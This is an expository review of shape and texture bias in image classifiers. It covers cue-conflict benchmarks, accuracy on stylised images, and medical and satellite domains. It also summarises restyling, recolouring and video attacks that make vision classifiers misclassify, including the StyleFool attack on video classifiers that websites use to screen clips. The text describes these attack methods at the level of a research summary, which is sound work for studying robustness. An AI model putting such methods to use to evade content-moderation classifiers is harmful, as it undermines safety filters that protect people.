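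Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes calculated to cause errors, had the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues tested 12 networks trained this way. As a group, these networks had clearly higher shape preferences than the standard network on the cue-conflict images but not on the new ones. The network trained on one of the strongest types of change had the highest shape-bias score of all 32 networks, 74%, and the lowest shape sensitivity, 0.43. Its texture sensitivity was 0.50, a little below the standard network's. It therefore seems to have given fewer texture answers when shape and texture conflicted, without becoming better at recognising shapes.

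Something similar happened when Kim and colleagues stored ResNets' numbers less precisely, using as few as 2 bits each instead of 32. The two sensitivities fell, as did accuracy on ImageNet, but shape preference on the cue-conflict images rose. Random answers would give a shape-bias score of about 50%, so a network that starts at 22% can move towards shape just by losing the ability to recognise either cue.

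### How far the new comparisons can be trusted

Kim and colleagues checked their benchmark by first predicting how five kinds of training would affect shape preference. They expected four kinds, such as distorting texture, to increase it and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. Their benchmark produced all five expected results, while the cue-conflict images produced only the increase from distorting texture. They also tried the methods of Tartaglini and colleagues and of Burgert and colleagues, which did not show the expected increase.

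This check is reliable only if the expectations are correct. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes in fine detail, so it could plausibly make the network classify by texture less often when texture and shape conflict. If it does, the cue-conflict result is correct even though the network's sensitivity to shape has not increased. The results of Burgert and colleagues could also differ because their method measures how much accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on a cue. That dependence need not change in the same way as recognition of isolated cues.

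The choice of classes also affects the results. When Kim and colleagues used classes without an especially distinctive shape or texture, none of the four kinds of training that should favour shape produced a significant difference, but adversarial training did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can recognise a cue at all, but the results may not apply to ordinary objects whose shape and surface are both less distinctive.

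Kim and colleagues tested six larger transformers. Three were from OpenCLIP, which learned from about two billion captioned images, and three were from DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without labels. They trained a readout on ImageNet for each model. All six showed a significant shape preference on the new pictures, but the OpenCLIP models gave no consistent result on the cue-conflict images. The preference may come partly from experience with drawings, which are probably more common in the larger collections than in ImageNet.

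### Accuracy and the two cues

Among the 32 ResNet-50 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models showed the same association. This does not mean that sensitivity to both cues causes accuracy, because a network that is better at recognising objects in photographs may also be better at recognising altered pictures of them, whichever cue those pictures contain.

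Kim and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their view that shape preference is the more important contributor to accuracy. Recipe V2 produced the most accurate ResNet-50 in the comparison. Its shape and texture sensitivities were both much higher than the standard network's, but in each network the two were almost equal. PRIME raised shape sensitivity to 0.80, more than V2 did, yet improved ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point.

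The association also changes with architecture. Among convolutional networks with the same basic training, more accurate architectures were generally more sensitive to shape but less sensitive to texture. BagNet-9, which sees only patches nine pixels wide, scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, while ResNet-152 scored 0.64 for shape and 0.52 for texture. Shape sensitivity rose with the size of the theoretical receptive field, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and texture sensitivity fell almost as consistently. Wider receptive fields may help a network combine separate contours, but networks with wider fields are usually deeper too.

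A model can be highly sensitive to shape and still have a low shape-bias score. CMT-B, a transformer that combines convolution with attention, had a shape sensitivity of 0.89, the highest among the architectures tested, but its shape-bias score on the cue-conflict images was only 30%. Kim and colleagues attribute its high sensitivity to the way it combines local features into larger structures, although it also has higher ImageNet accuracy than the other models in that comparison.

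The relation between the cue-conflict score and accuracy depended on which networks Kim and colleagues compared. When they varied the training of ResNet-50, more accurate networks preferred texture. When they varied the architecture and kept the training similar, more accurate networks had a stronger preference for shape. These results need not conflict, because 12 of the 32 ResNet-50 networks had adversarial training, which generally lowers accuracy on photographs and raises the score. Those 12 networks alone could account for much of the association between accuracy and texture preference.

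### Accuracy on natural changes of style

ImageNet accuracy measures performance on photographs similar to those in training, so it doesn't show how well a model generalises to other kinds of picture. According to Burgert and colleagues, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), by Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper, found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalisation.

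ImageNet-R tests changes in style more directly. It contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. People made these renditions, so a change in style often comes with changes in proportion, contour and background that a style-transfer program would not make.

Dehghani and colleagues list accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-R for models available by 2023. For the first four models in the table, they trained a readout on ImageNet and left the other weights fixed. The last three models match pictures with class names and had no ImageNet training in this test.

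| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 86.7% | 89.9% |
| ViT-e/14, 4 billion weights | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| ViT-22B | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| CLIP | 76.2% | 88.9% |
| ViT-22B with a text model | 85.9% | 96.0% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 96.5% |

Large models can evidently recognise most objects across natural changes of style. CLIP was ten percentage points less accurate than ViT-L/16 on photographs but only one point less accurate on renditions. Accuracy on photographs therefore doesn't determine accuracy on other styles. CLIP's captioned training images probably included many paintings and cartoons, so these styles may have been much less of a domain shift for CLIP than for a network trained only on ImageNet.

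The shape-bias score adds little to this explanation. ViT-22B scored 87% on the cue-conflict images, compared with about 60% for CLIP, and was also more accurate on ImageNet-R. But ViT-22B is far larger and was trained on about ten times as many images. Its record shape-bias score came from a version whose weights were all trained further, while the version in the table had fixed weights. ViT-e/14 also matched ViT-22B on ImageNet-R with less than a fifth as many weights. The best models in 2023 misclassified only about 4% of ImageNet-R images, which leaves little room to test whether a stronger preference for shape would improve their accuracy.

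### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

All the comparisons so far use everyday objects, which usually have a distinctive shape. Burgert and colleagues applied their cue-suppression method to three domains, with five image collections in each. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each collection, then shuffled, smoothed or greyed the test images as before.

The collections have different numbers of classes, so guessing succeeds more often in some than in others. To allow for this, Burgert and colleagues rescaled accuracy with

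relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

If a network gets 90% right on a collection with ten classes, where guessing would get 10%, and 50% right after the images are smoothed, its relative accuracy is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.5. This means it has lost half of its accuracy above chance.

On everyday photographs, shuffling squares of the image reduced performance the most, especially when the squares were small. Smoothing and removing colour had much less effect. This extends the finding about local shape to collections of flowers, pets and other objects.

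Removing colour had the largest effect on most collections of medical images, including stained tissue, blood cells and photographs of skin, where colour can help with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were an exception because they were already grey. Weakening texture caused moderate losses for tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin and the retina.

On satellite and aerial images, weakening texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five collections. Removing colour also lowered it noticeably, while shuffling did less harm than it did with everyday photographs. This is probably because many of the classes are kinds of land, such as farmland or residential areas, which have a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. A network that ignored texture in favour of outline would therefore be using the wrong cue for these classes.

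Part of the difference between domains could come from the networks' starting weights. In the main comparison, the networks for everyday photographs started from ImageNet weights, while those for medical and satellite images started from random weights. Burgert and colleagues also tested the reverse. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced the losses from weakening texture or removing colour in satellite images by up to 20%, and increased the losses from shuffling by up to 7%. Everyday-photograph networks that started from random weights relied more on texture and colour than those that started from ImageNet weights. Each domain still showed broadly the same pattern, so the choice of starting weights increases the difference between domains but doesn't seem to cause it.

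The medical results are less certain than the others because some of the networks were poor classifiers. The network for retinal images got only 57.5% right, or 44.5% when each class counted equally. When a network starts so close to chance, the formula divides by a small number, so a small change in accuracy becomes a large change on the rescaled measure.

Reliance on colour or texture can also be useful within one image collection but fail outside it. A tissue classifier may use colour differences caused by disease, by the laboratory's staining, or by both. Removing colour lowers accuracy in each case, so cue suppression doesn't show whether the classifier's use of colour is medically meaningful or would fail at another hospital. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work on skin lesions suggesting that making a network rely more on shape may be counterproductive, because shape, texture and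 colour are all relevant to the diagnosis.

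## Deliberate style changes that mislead networks, and what people see in them

Researchers made most of the restyled pictures described so far to learn how networks recognise objects. Other researchers restyle images to make a network misclassify them, hoping that people will still see the same object. If networks rely on style more than people do, such images should be easy to make.

Most methods of misleading networks alter each pixel so slightly that people can't see the change. An unrestricted adversarial example has no such limit, so it may have new colours, new textures or a whole new style. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which introduces a method of recolouring photographs, mentions earlier work that gave a traffic sign a rusty surface.

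*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines such an image by three conditions: people give it the same label as the original, the network classifies the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly, and people find it about as natural as unaltered photographs. *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (Zhou, Pei and Zhan, 2022) drops the naturalness requirement and accepts any style as long as people recognise the same category.

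People can recognise the object in an image that looks unnatural. For example, they still call the cat with elephant skin a cat, even though the image is obviously fake. Most studies of these attacks tested people only on whether the images looked natural, so they don't show whether people could still recognise the objects.

### Why weight on style would make a network easier to mislead

Suppose a toy classifier decides whether a picture shows a cat by adding up evidence from shape and evidence from style. Real networks don't separate the two so neatly.

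score = w_shape · e_shape + w_style · e_style

A simple classifier might multiply the shape evidence and the style evidence by separate weights, add the results, and answer "cat" if the score is positive. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both kinds of evidence are +1. A new style changes the style evidence to −1 and leaves the shape evidence at +1. With a weight of 0.3 on shape and 0.7 on style, the score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the classifier gets the image wrong. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and the answer is still "cat".

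If the shape evidence changed to −1 instead, the classifier that relies on style would be right (+0.4) and the one that relies on shape would be wrong (−0.8). So more weight on shape protects a classifier only against changes that leave the shape alone. Those changes matter here because altering a cat's shape that much would probably change what people see too. The argument therefore holds only if people rely on shape and networks rely on style.

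A new style can also damage the shape evidence, for example by covering contours with brushstrokes. If that evidence falls from +1 to +0.1, the classifier that relies on shape gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01 and is wrong too. An error on a restyled picture therefore doesn't prove that a classifier gives style more weight than shape.

### Photographs with the style of another class

Zhou and colleagues tested restyling on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, such as frog, dog and truck. They took each style from a picture of the class they wanted the network to predict. To find effective styles, they trained two helper networks, one on features that survive small pixel changes and one on features that don't, and looked for styles that both helper networks confidently assigned to the chosen class. They then used style transfer to apply these styles to photographs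 of other objects. The method did not need the weights of the network under attack.

The table shows the networks' accuracy after restyling and after a pixel attack, which makes the kind of small changes used in adversarial training.

| Network | Original photographs | After the pixel attack | After restyling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 95.3% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 46.1% | 21.7% |
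| A variant of adversarial training | 91.9% | 44.8% | 21.6% |
| Trained only on features that survive small pixel changes | 78.7% | 38.0% | 4.9% |

Zhou and colleagues report that restyling succeeded on 95.9% of images against the standard ResNet-18 and 78.3% against the adversarially trained network. The pixel attack succeeded on only 53.9% against the adversarially trained network but did slightly better than restyling against the standard one, so restyling had an advantage only against networks that resist small pixel changes.

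The success rates are the percentages of images that a network got wrong, so they seem to include its errors on the original photographs. The adversarially trained network misclassified 16.5% of those photographs even without an attack. Of the photographs it classified correctly, restyling misled it on about 74% and the pixel attack on about 45%. The preprint also gives two success rates, 57.2% and 55.2%, for what appears to be the same pixel attack on the variant network. Small differences in the preprint's results therefore mean little, but the gap between restyling and the pixel attack is far larger.

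### Where the errors land

A high error rate alone doesn't show that a network followed the new style. Even randomly chosen painting styles reduce ResNet-50's top-five accuracy to 16.4%, and domain shift could explain part of that drop. As with cue-conflict images, the wrong answers are more informative than the error rate. They should match the style's class if the network follows the style, but be spread across many classes if the picture is just unfamiliar.

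The standard ResNet-18 got 95.9% of the restyled images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get about 10.7% of the images. When Zhou and colleagues aimed at a particular class, the network predicted that class for 64.6% of images on average. The rate was 90.6% for frog, 90.2% for truck, 71.7% for deer, 47.1% for dog and 45.9% for automobile. The lowest of these rates is more than four times 10.7%, which is good evidence that the borrowed style influenced the network's answer.

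Zhou and colleagues think the method works best for classes with a distinctive style, such as frog and deer, and less well for dogs and cats, which resemble each other. Trucks and automobiles don't fit this explanation. Both are painted vehicles usually seen on roads, yet the method succeeded twice as often with truck as the target as with automobile. The results also depend on the network. GoogLeNet classified only 8.9% of the images with a cat's style as cats, no more than scattered errors would produce.

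Errors can also concentrate on one class for reasons that have little to do with its style. Zhou and colleagues mention that zebra stripes often led to the answer "frog", although CIFAR-10 has no zebra class and frogs don't have such stripes. "Frog" may therefore be a common answer to many unfamiliar patterns, in which case domain shift could account for part of the 90.6%. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often pictures with the styles of other classes also produced "frog", which would settle this. They also selected the styles for their effect on the helper networks, so their results show that some styles mislead networks, but not that a typical frog's style would.

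The background is a third possible cause. Zhou and colleagues show a picture of a forest with no animal in it that their classifier labelled "deer", presumably because many deer in the training photographs stand among trees. Their restyling changed backgrounds more than objects, so a ship with deer style might become a "deer" because the area around it now looks like a forest, rather than because its surface looks like a deer's. Restyling only the object in some pictures and only the background in others would separate these causes, but the experiment always restyled the whole picture.

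Colour can have the same effect. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) adjusted a program that colours greyscale photographs until a network misclassified the picture as an object they had chosen. When they chose tench, a kind of fish, the program turned a grey road blue, and the network classified the picture as tench although the car on the road was still clearly visible. They suggest that the network treated the blue as water. When they chose golf cart, the whole picture turned green, and they point out that photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass.

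They also developed a method that adds texture from a picture of the chosen class by matching Gram matrices. Three networks classified 98% to 99.8% of the altered images as the chosen class. The method also adjusted each image directly to raise the network's score for that class, so the success rate combines the effect of the texture with that of an ordinary attack and is weaker evidence of reliance on texture than it seems.

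Testing the images on other networks helps to separate the two effects, because adjustments made for one network often fail on another. Texture images made for ResNet-50 misled it 99.0% of the time, but misled DenseNet-121 only 24.5% of the time and VGG-19 34.8%, so most of their effect was evidently specific to ResNet-50. They still carried over better than images from the pixel attacks that Bhattad and colleagues tested, which misled the other two networks at most 17.3% of the time. This suggests that the networks share some reliance on texture, although the VGG-19 result may be higher because the method took its texture statistics from that network.

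In *StyleFool*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested whether restyling could mislead video classifiers, which websites use to find violent or illegal clips. They chose a style image with colours similar to the clip's, restyled every frame, and then added small pixel changes by trial and error until the classifier gave a wrong answer. For one collection of clips showing human actions, restyling alone misled a convolutional classifier called C3D on more than half of them. The other clips also needed the pixel changes, so the final success rate of 100% isn't due to style alone.

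Cao and colleagues also tried to make the classifier name a particular action. Restyling raised its score for that action, but often not enough to change the answer. If the style of a class were strong evidence for it, using a style image that the classifier confidently assigned to the chosen action should have reduced the work left for the pixel-changing stage. On the same collection, however, the program had to query the classifier about 55,500 times per clip with such styles and about 52,300 times with random ones. A second collection gave the same order. Only styles that also matched the clip's colours reduced the number, to about 44,100 in the first collection. These averages are uncertain because they come from only 25 clips per collection, but they give little support to the idea that the classifier simply followed the style's class.

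### Why adversarial training gives limited protection

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Fazlija and colleagues used had learned to resist changes to each pixel of up to 4 steps on a colour scale of 255. Restyling makes much larger changes. For example, if a grey road had a value of 128 in all three colour channels and its blue version had values of 60, 100 and 180, the largest change would be 68 steps, or 17 times the limit. The training included no changes of that size, so it did not teach the network to ignore them.

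Adversarial training with small pixel changes also gives the network little reason to stop using style. In the toy example, a tiny change to each pixel might lower the style evidence from +1 to +0.9. The classifier with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would still score 0.93, so the training might not change its weights. This would explain the result for the last network in the table, which had learned only from features that survive small pixel changes. Restyling misled it on 95.1% of images, so those features must have included cues that restyling can change, even though adversarially trained networks tend to have higher shape-bias scores.

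Adversarial training may protect networks better against fine changes than against broad ones. Bhattad and colleagues took the images they had made for ResNet-50 and tested them on two versions of ResNet-152. The texture images misled the standard version 11% to 22% of the time and the adversarially trained version only 2% to 7% of the time. The colour images misled the standard version 7% to 17% of the time and the adversarially trained version 10% to 19% of the time, so adversarial training gave no clear protection against them. The added texture consists of fine detail, like the changes in pixel attacks, whereas the new colours cover large, smooth areas. These rates understate the danger to the adversarially trained network, because the images were not adapted to it.

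Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, adapted their images to adversarially trained networks. They passed a photograph through the early layers of a network and changed only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, the statistics that AdaIN uses for style. They searched for changes that caused the target network to make mistakes, then used a decoder to turn the altered feature maps back into an image that mostly kept the objects' layout.

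One adversarially trained network classified 77.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 41.4% under a pixel attack and to 7.1% under the change of style statistics. For a network trained on ImageNet, the figures were 51.3%, 12.5% and 1.3%. Xu and colleagues also passed photographs through the decoder without changing their style, and the two networks scored 77.4% and 54.0%. The errors therefore came from the altered statistics, not from rebuilding the image.

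But this method searches for any change in the statistics that causes an error. It doesn't give a photograph the style of another class, so there is no style class to compare the errors with. The results show that networks are sensitive to these statistics, but not whether a network treated the new style as evidence for a particular class.

In a preliminary experiment, Xu and colleagues trained networks on different kinds of altered image. Training on pixel changes reduced the success of pixel attacks by 55% and of Bhattad and colleagues' method by 22%, but gave no protection against changes in style statistics. Training on changed style statistics reduced the success of attacks on those statistics by 27% and of attacks on hue and saturation by 13%, but didn't help against pixel attacks or Bhattad and colleagues' method. Xu and colleagues conclude that each kind of training may protect only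 against its own kind of change. However, training on Bhattad and colleagues' images reduced the success of pixel attacks by 38%, slightly more than the 34% reduction for Bhattad and colleagues' own method, which doesn't fit this conclusion well.

### What the studies asked people

Zhou and colleagues claim that convolutional networks give style more weight than people do and are therefore easier to deceive, but their experiments tested only networks. They also asked whether the new images change people's judgements, but relied on their own inspection of some of the images to answer. They concluded that the objects' shapes were well preserved and that people could recognise them accurately. However, they knew what each picture showed, and even the original images, at 32 pixels wide, contain little detail.

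Making the style stronger increased the success rate against the standard ResNet-18 from 51% to 86%, but it also increasingly damaged the object. The most misleading images may therefore also be hard for people, who were less accurate than the best models on Stylized-ImageNet.

Other studies did test people, but asked them how the images looked rather than what the images showed. The table includes *SemanticAdv* (2019), which edits facial attributes such as hair colour.

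| Study | People tested | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Nothing |
| Xu and colleagues | 110 | Which image of a pair was realistic |
| Bhattad and colleagues | 598 | Which image of a pair was realistic |
| Cao and colleagues | 160 | Whether clips looked natural and real |
| *SemanticAdv* | 77 | Which image of a pair looked reasonable |
| Fazlija and colleagues | 346 | How modified each image looked |

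Bhattad and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used almost the same procedure, in which participants saw an original image and its altered version together for three seconds and were asked to choose the realistic one. If people couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the altered image half the time. They chose it 47.6% of the time for the most convincing version of Bhattad and colleagues' colour method, 43.3% for the most convincing version of their texture method, and 41.9% for Xu and colleagues' style changes. People therefore noticed something, but not reliably. The test didn't measure whether they recognised the object, since a person could pick the original without identifying anything in either image.

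In a video study by Cao and colleagues, participants called 51% of the altered clips and 57% of the originals natural. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the altered clips remained comfortable to watch. Fazlija and colleagues point out that failing to prove a difference between two sets of images doesn't prove that they look the same. When participants compared an original clip with an altered one, 32% identified the altered clip correctly and 31% chose the wrong one. The rest said that both were real, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. This comparison is better evidence that the changes were hard to notice, but Cao and colleagues didn't ask participants to name the action in the clip.

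Fazlija and colleagues tested naturalness more strictly. Participants first passed tests of colour vision and attention to instructions, and read about common ways to edit images. They then rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The altered images came from six existing methods, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, and were made to mislead an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

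| Method | People | Success against the network | Rating of altered images | Rating of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in hue and saturation | 74 | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Colour method of Bhattad and colleagues | 61 | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| *Natural Color Fool* | 61 | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 50 | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 50 | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
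| ACA (diffusion) | 50 | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted a difference of up to 0.2 between the two ratings, but the smallest, for AdvPP, was 1.11, so none of the methods came close to producing natural-looking images. *Natural Color Fool* argues that colour changes usually look more natural than texture changes, but its own images received the lowest rating. The comparison included no method that transfers texture, so it can't show which kind of change looks more natural. The alterations were most obvious for the method with the highest success rate and least obvious for the one with the lowest.

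The colour method of Bhattad and colleagues did much worse here than in their own study, where people chose its images almost half the time. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Misleading an adversarially trained network may take stronger colour changes than misleading the standard ResNet-50 that Bhattad and colleagues attacked. Their participants also had only three seconds to look, whereas the participants here had more time and had just read about image editing.

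A low rating also doesn't mean that people failed to recognise the object. An orange lizard can look definitely modified and still be recognisable as a lizard. By Fazlija and colleagues' definition, these methods fail because their images look unnatural, but they didn't measure whether people would still give the images the same labels. This is worth checking for ACA, whose outputs they describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

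Automatic checks can't replace this test. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight standard measures of image quality, *Natural Color Fool* scored best, the opposite of what people thought. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of restyled images for testing classifiers, acknowledges that restyling can make the main object unrecognisable to people. It rejects checking every image by hand as too tedious and uses an automatic filter to choose suitable styles. To check the choice, it divides a classifier's accuracy on restyled images by its accuracy on the originals, and all the chosen styles scored above 0.8. But a classifier may use cues that people don't notice, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people can still recognise the objects.

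In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) did ask people what images showed, but they did not change the style of photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. One might answer "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They used two convolutional networks and two transformers, and tested every possible pair among the four. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the two networks' answers.

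Each network matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it, about the rate expected by chance. Averaged over the four networks, agreement had to be close to 50% whatever people chose, because a person choosing between two opposite answers always agrees with one network and disagrees with the other. One network could still have matched people better than the others, but none did. People's choices were not random, since the majority view of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

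A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. Resistance to small pixel changes therefore doesn't make a network categorise images as people do, even when nobody has tried to mislead that network with a new style.
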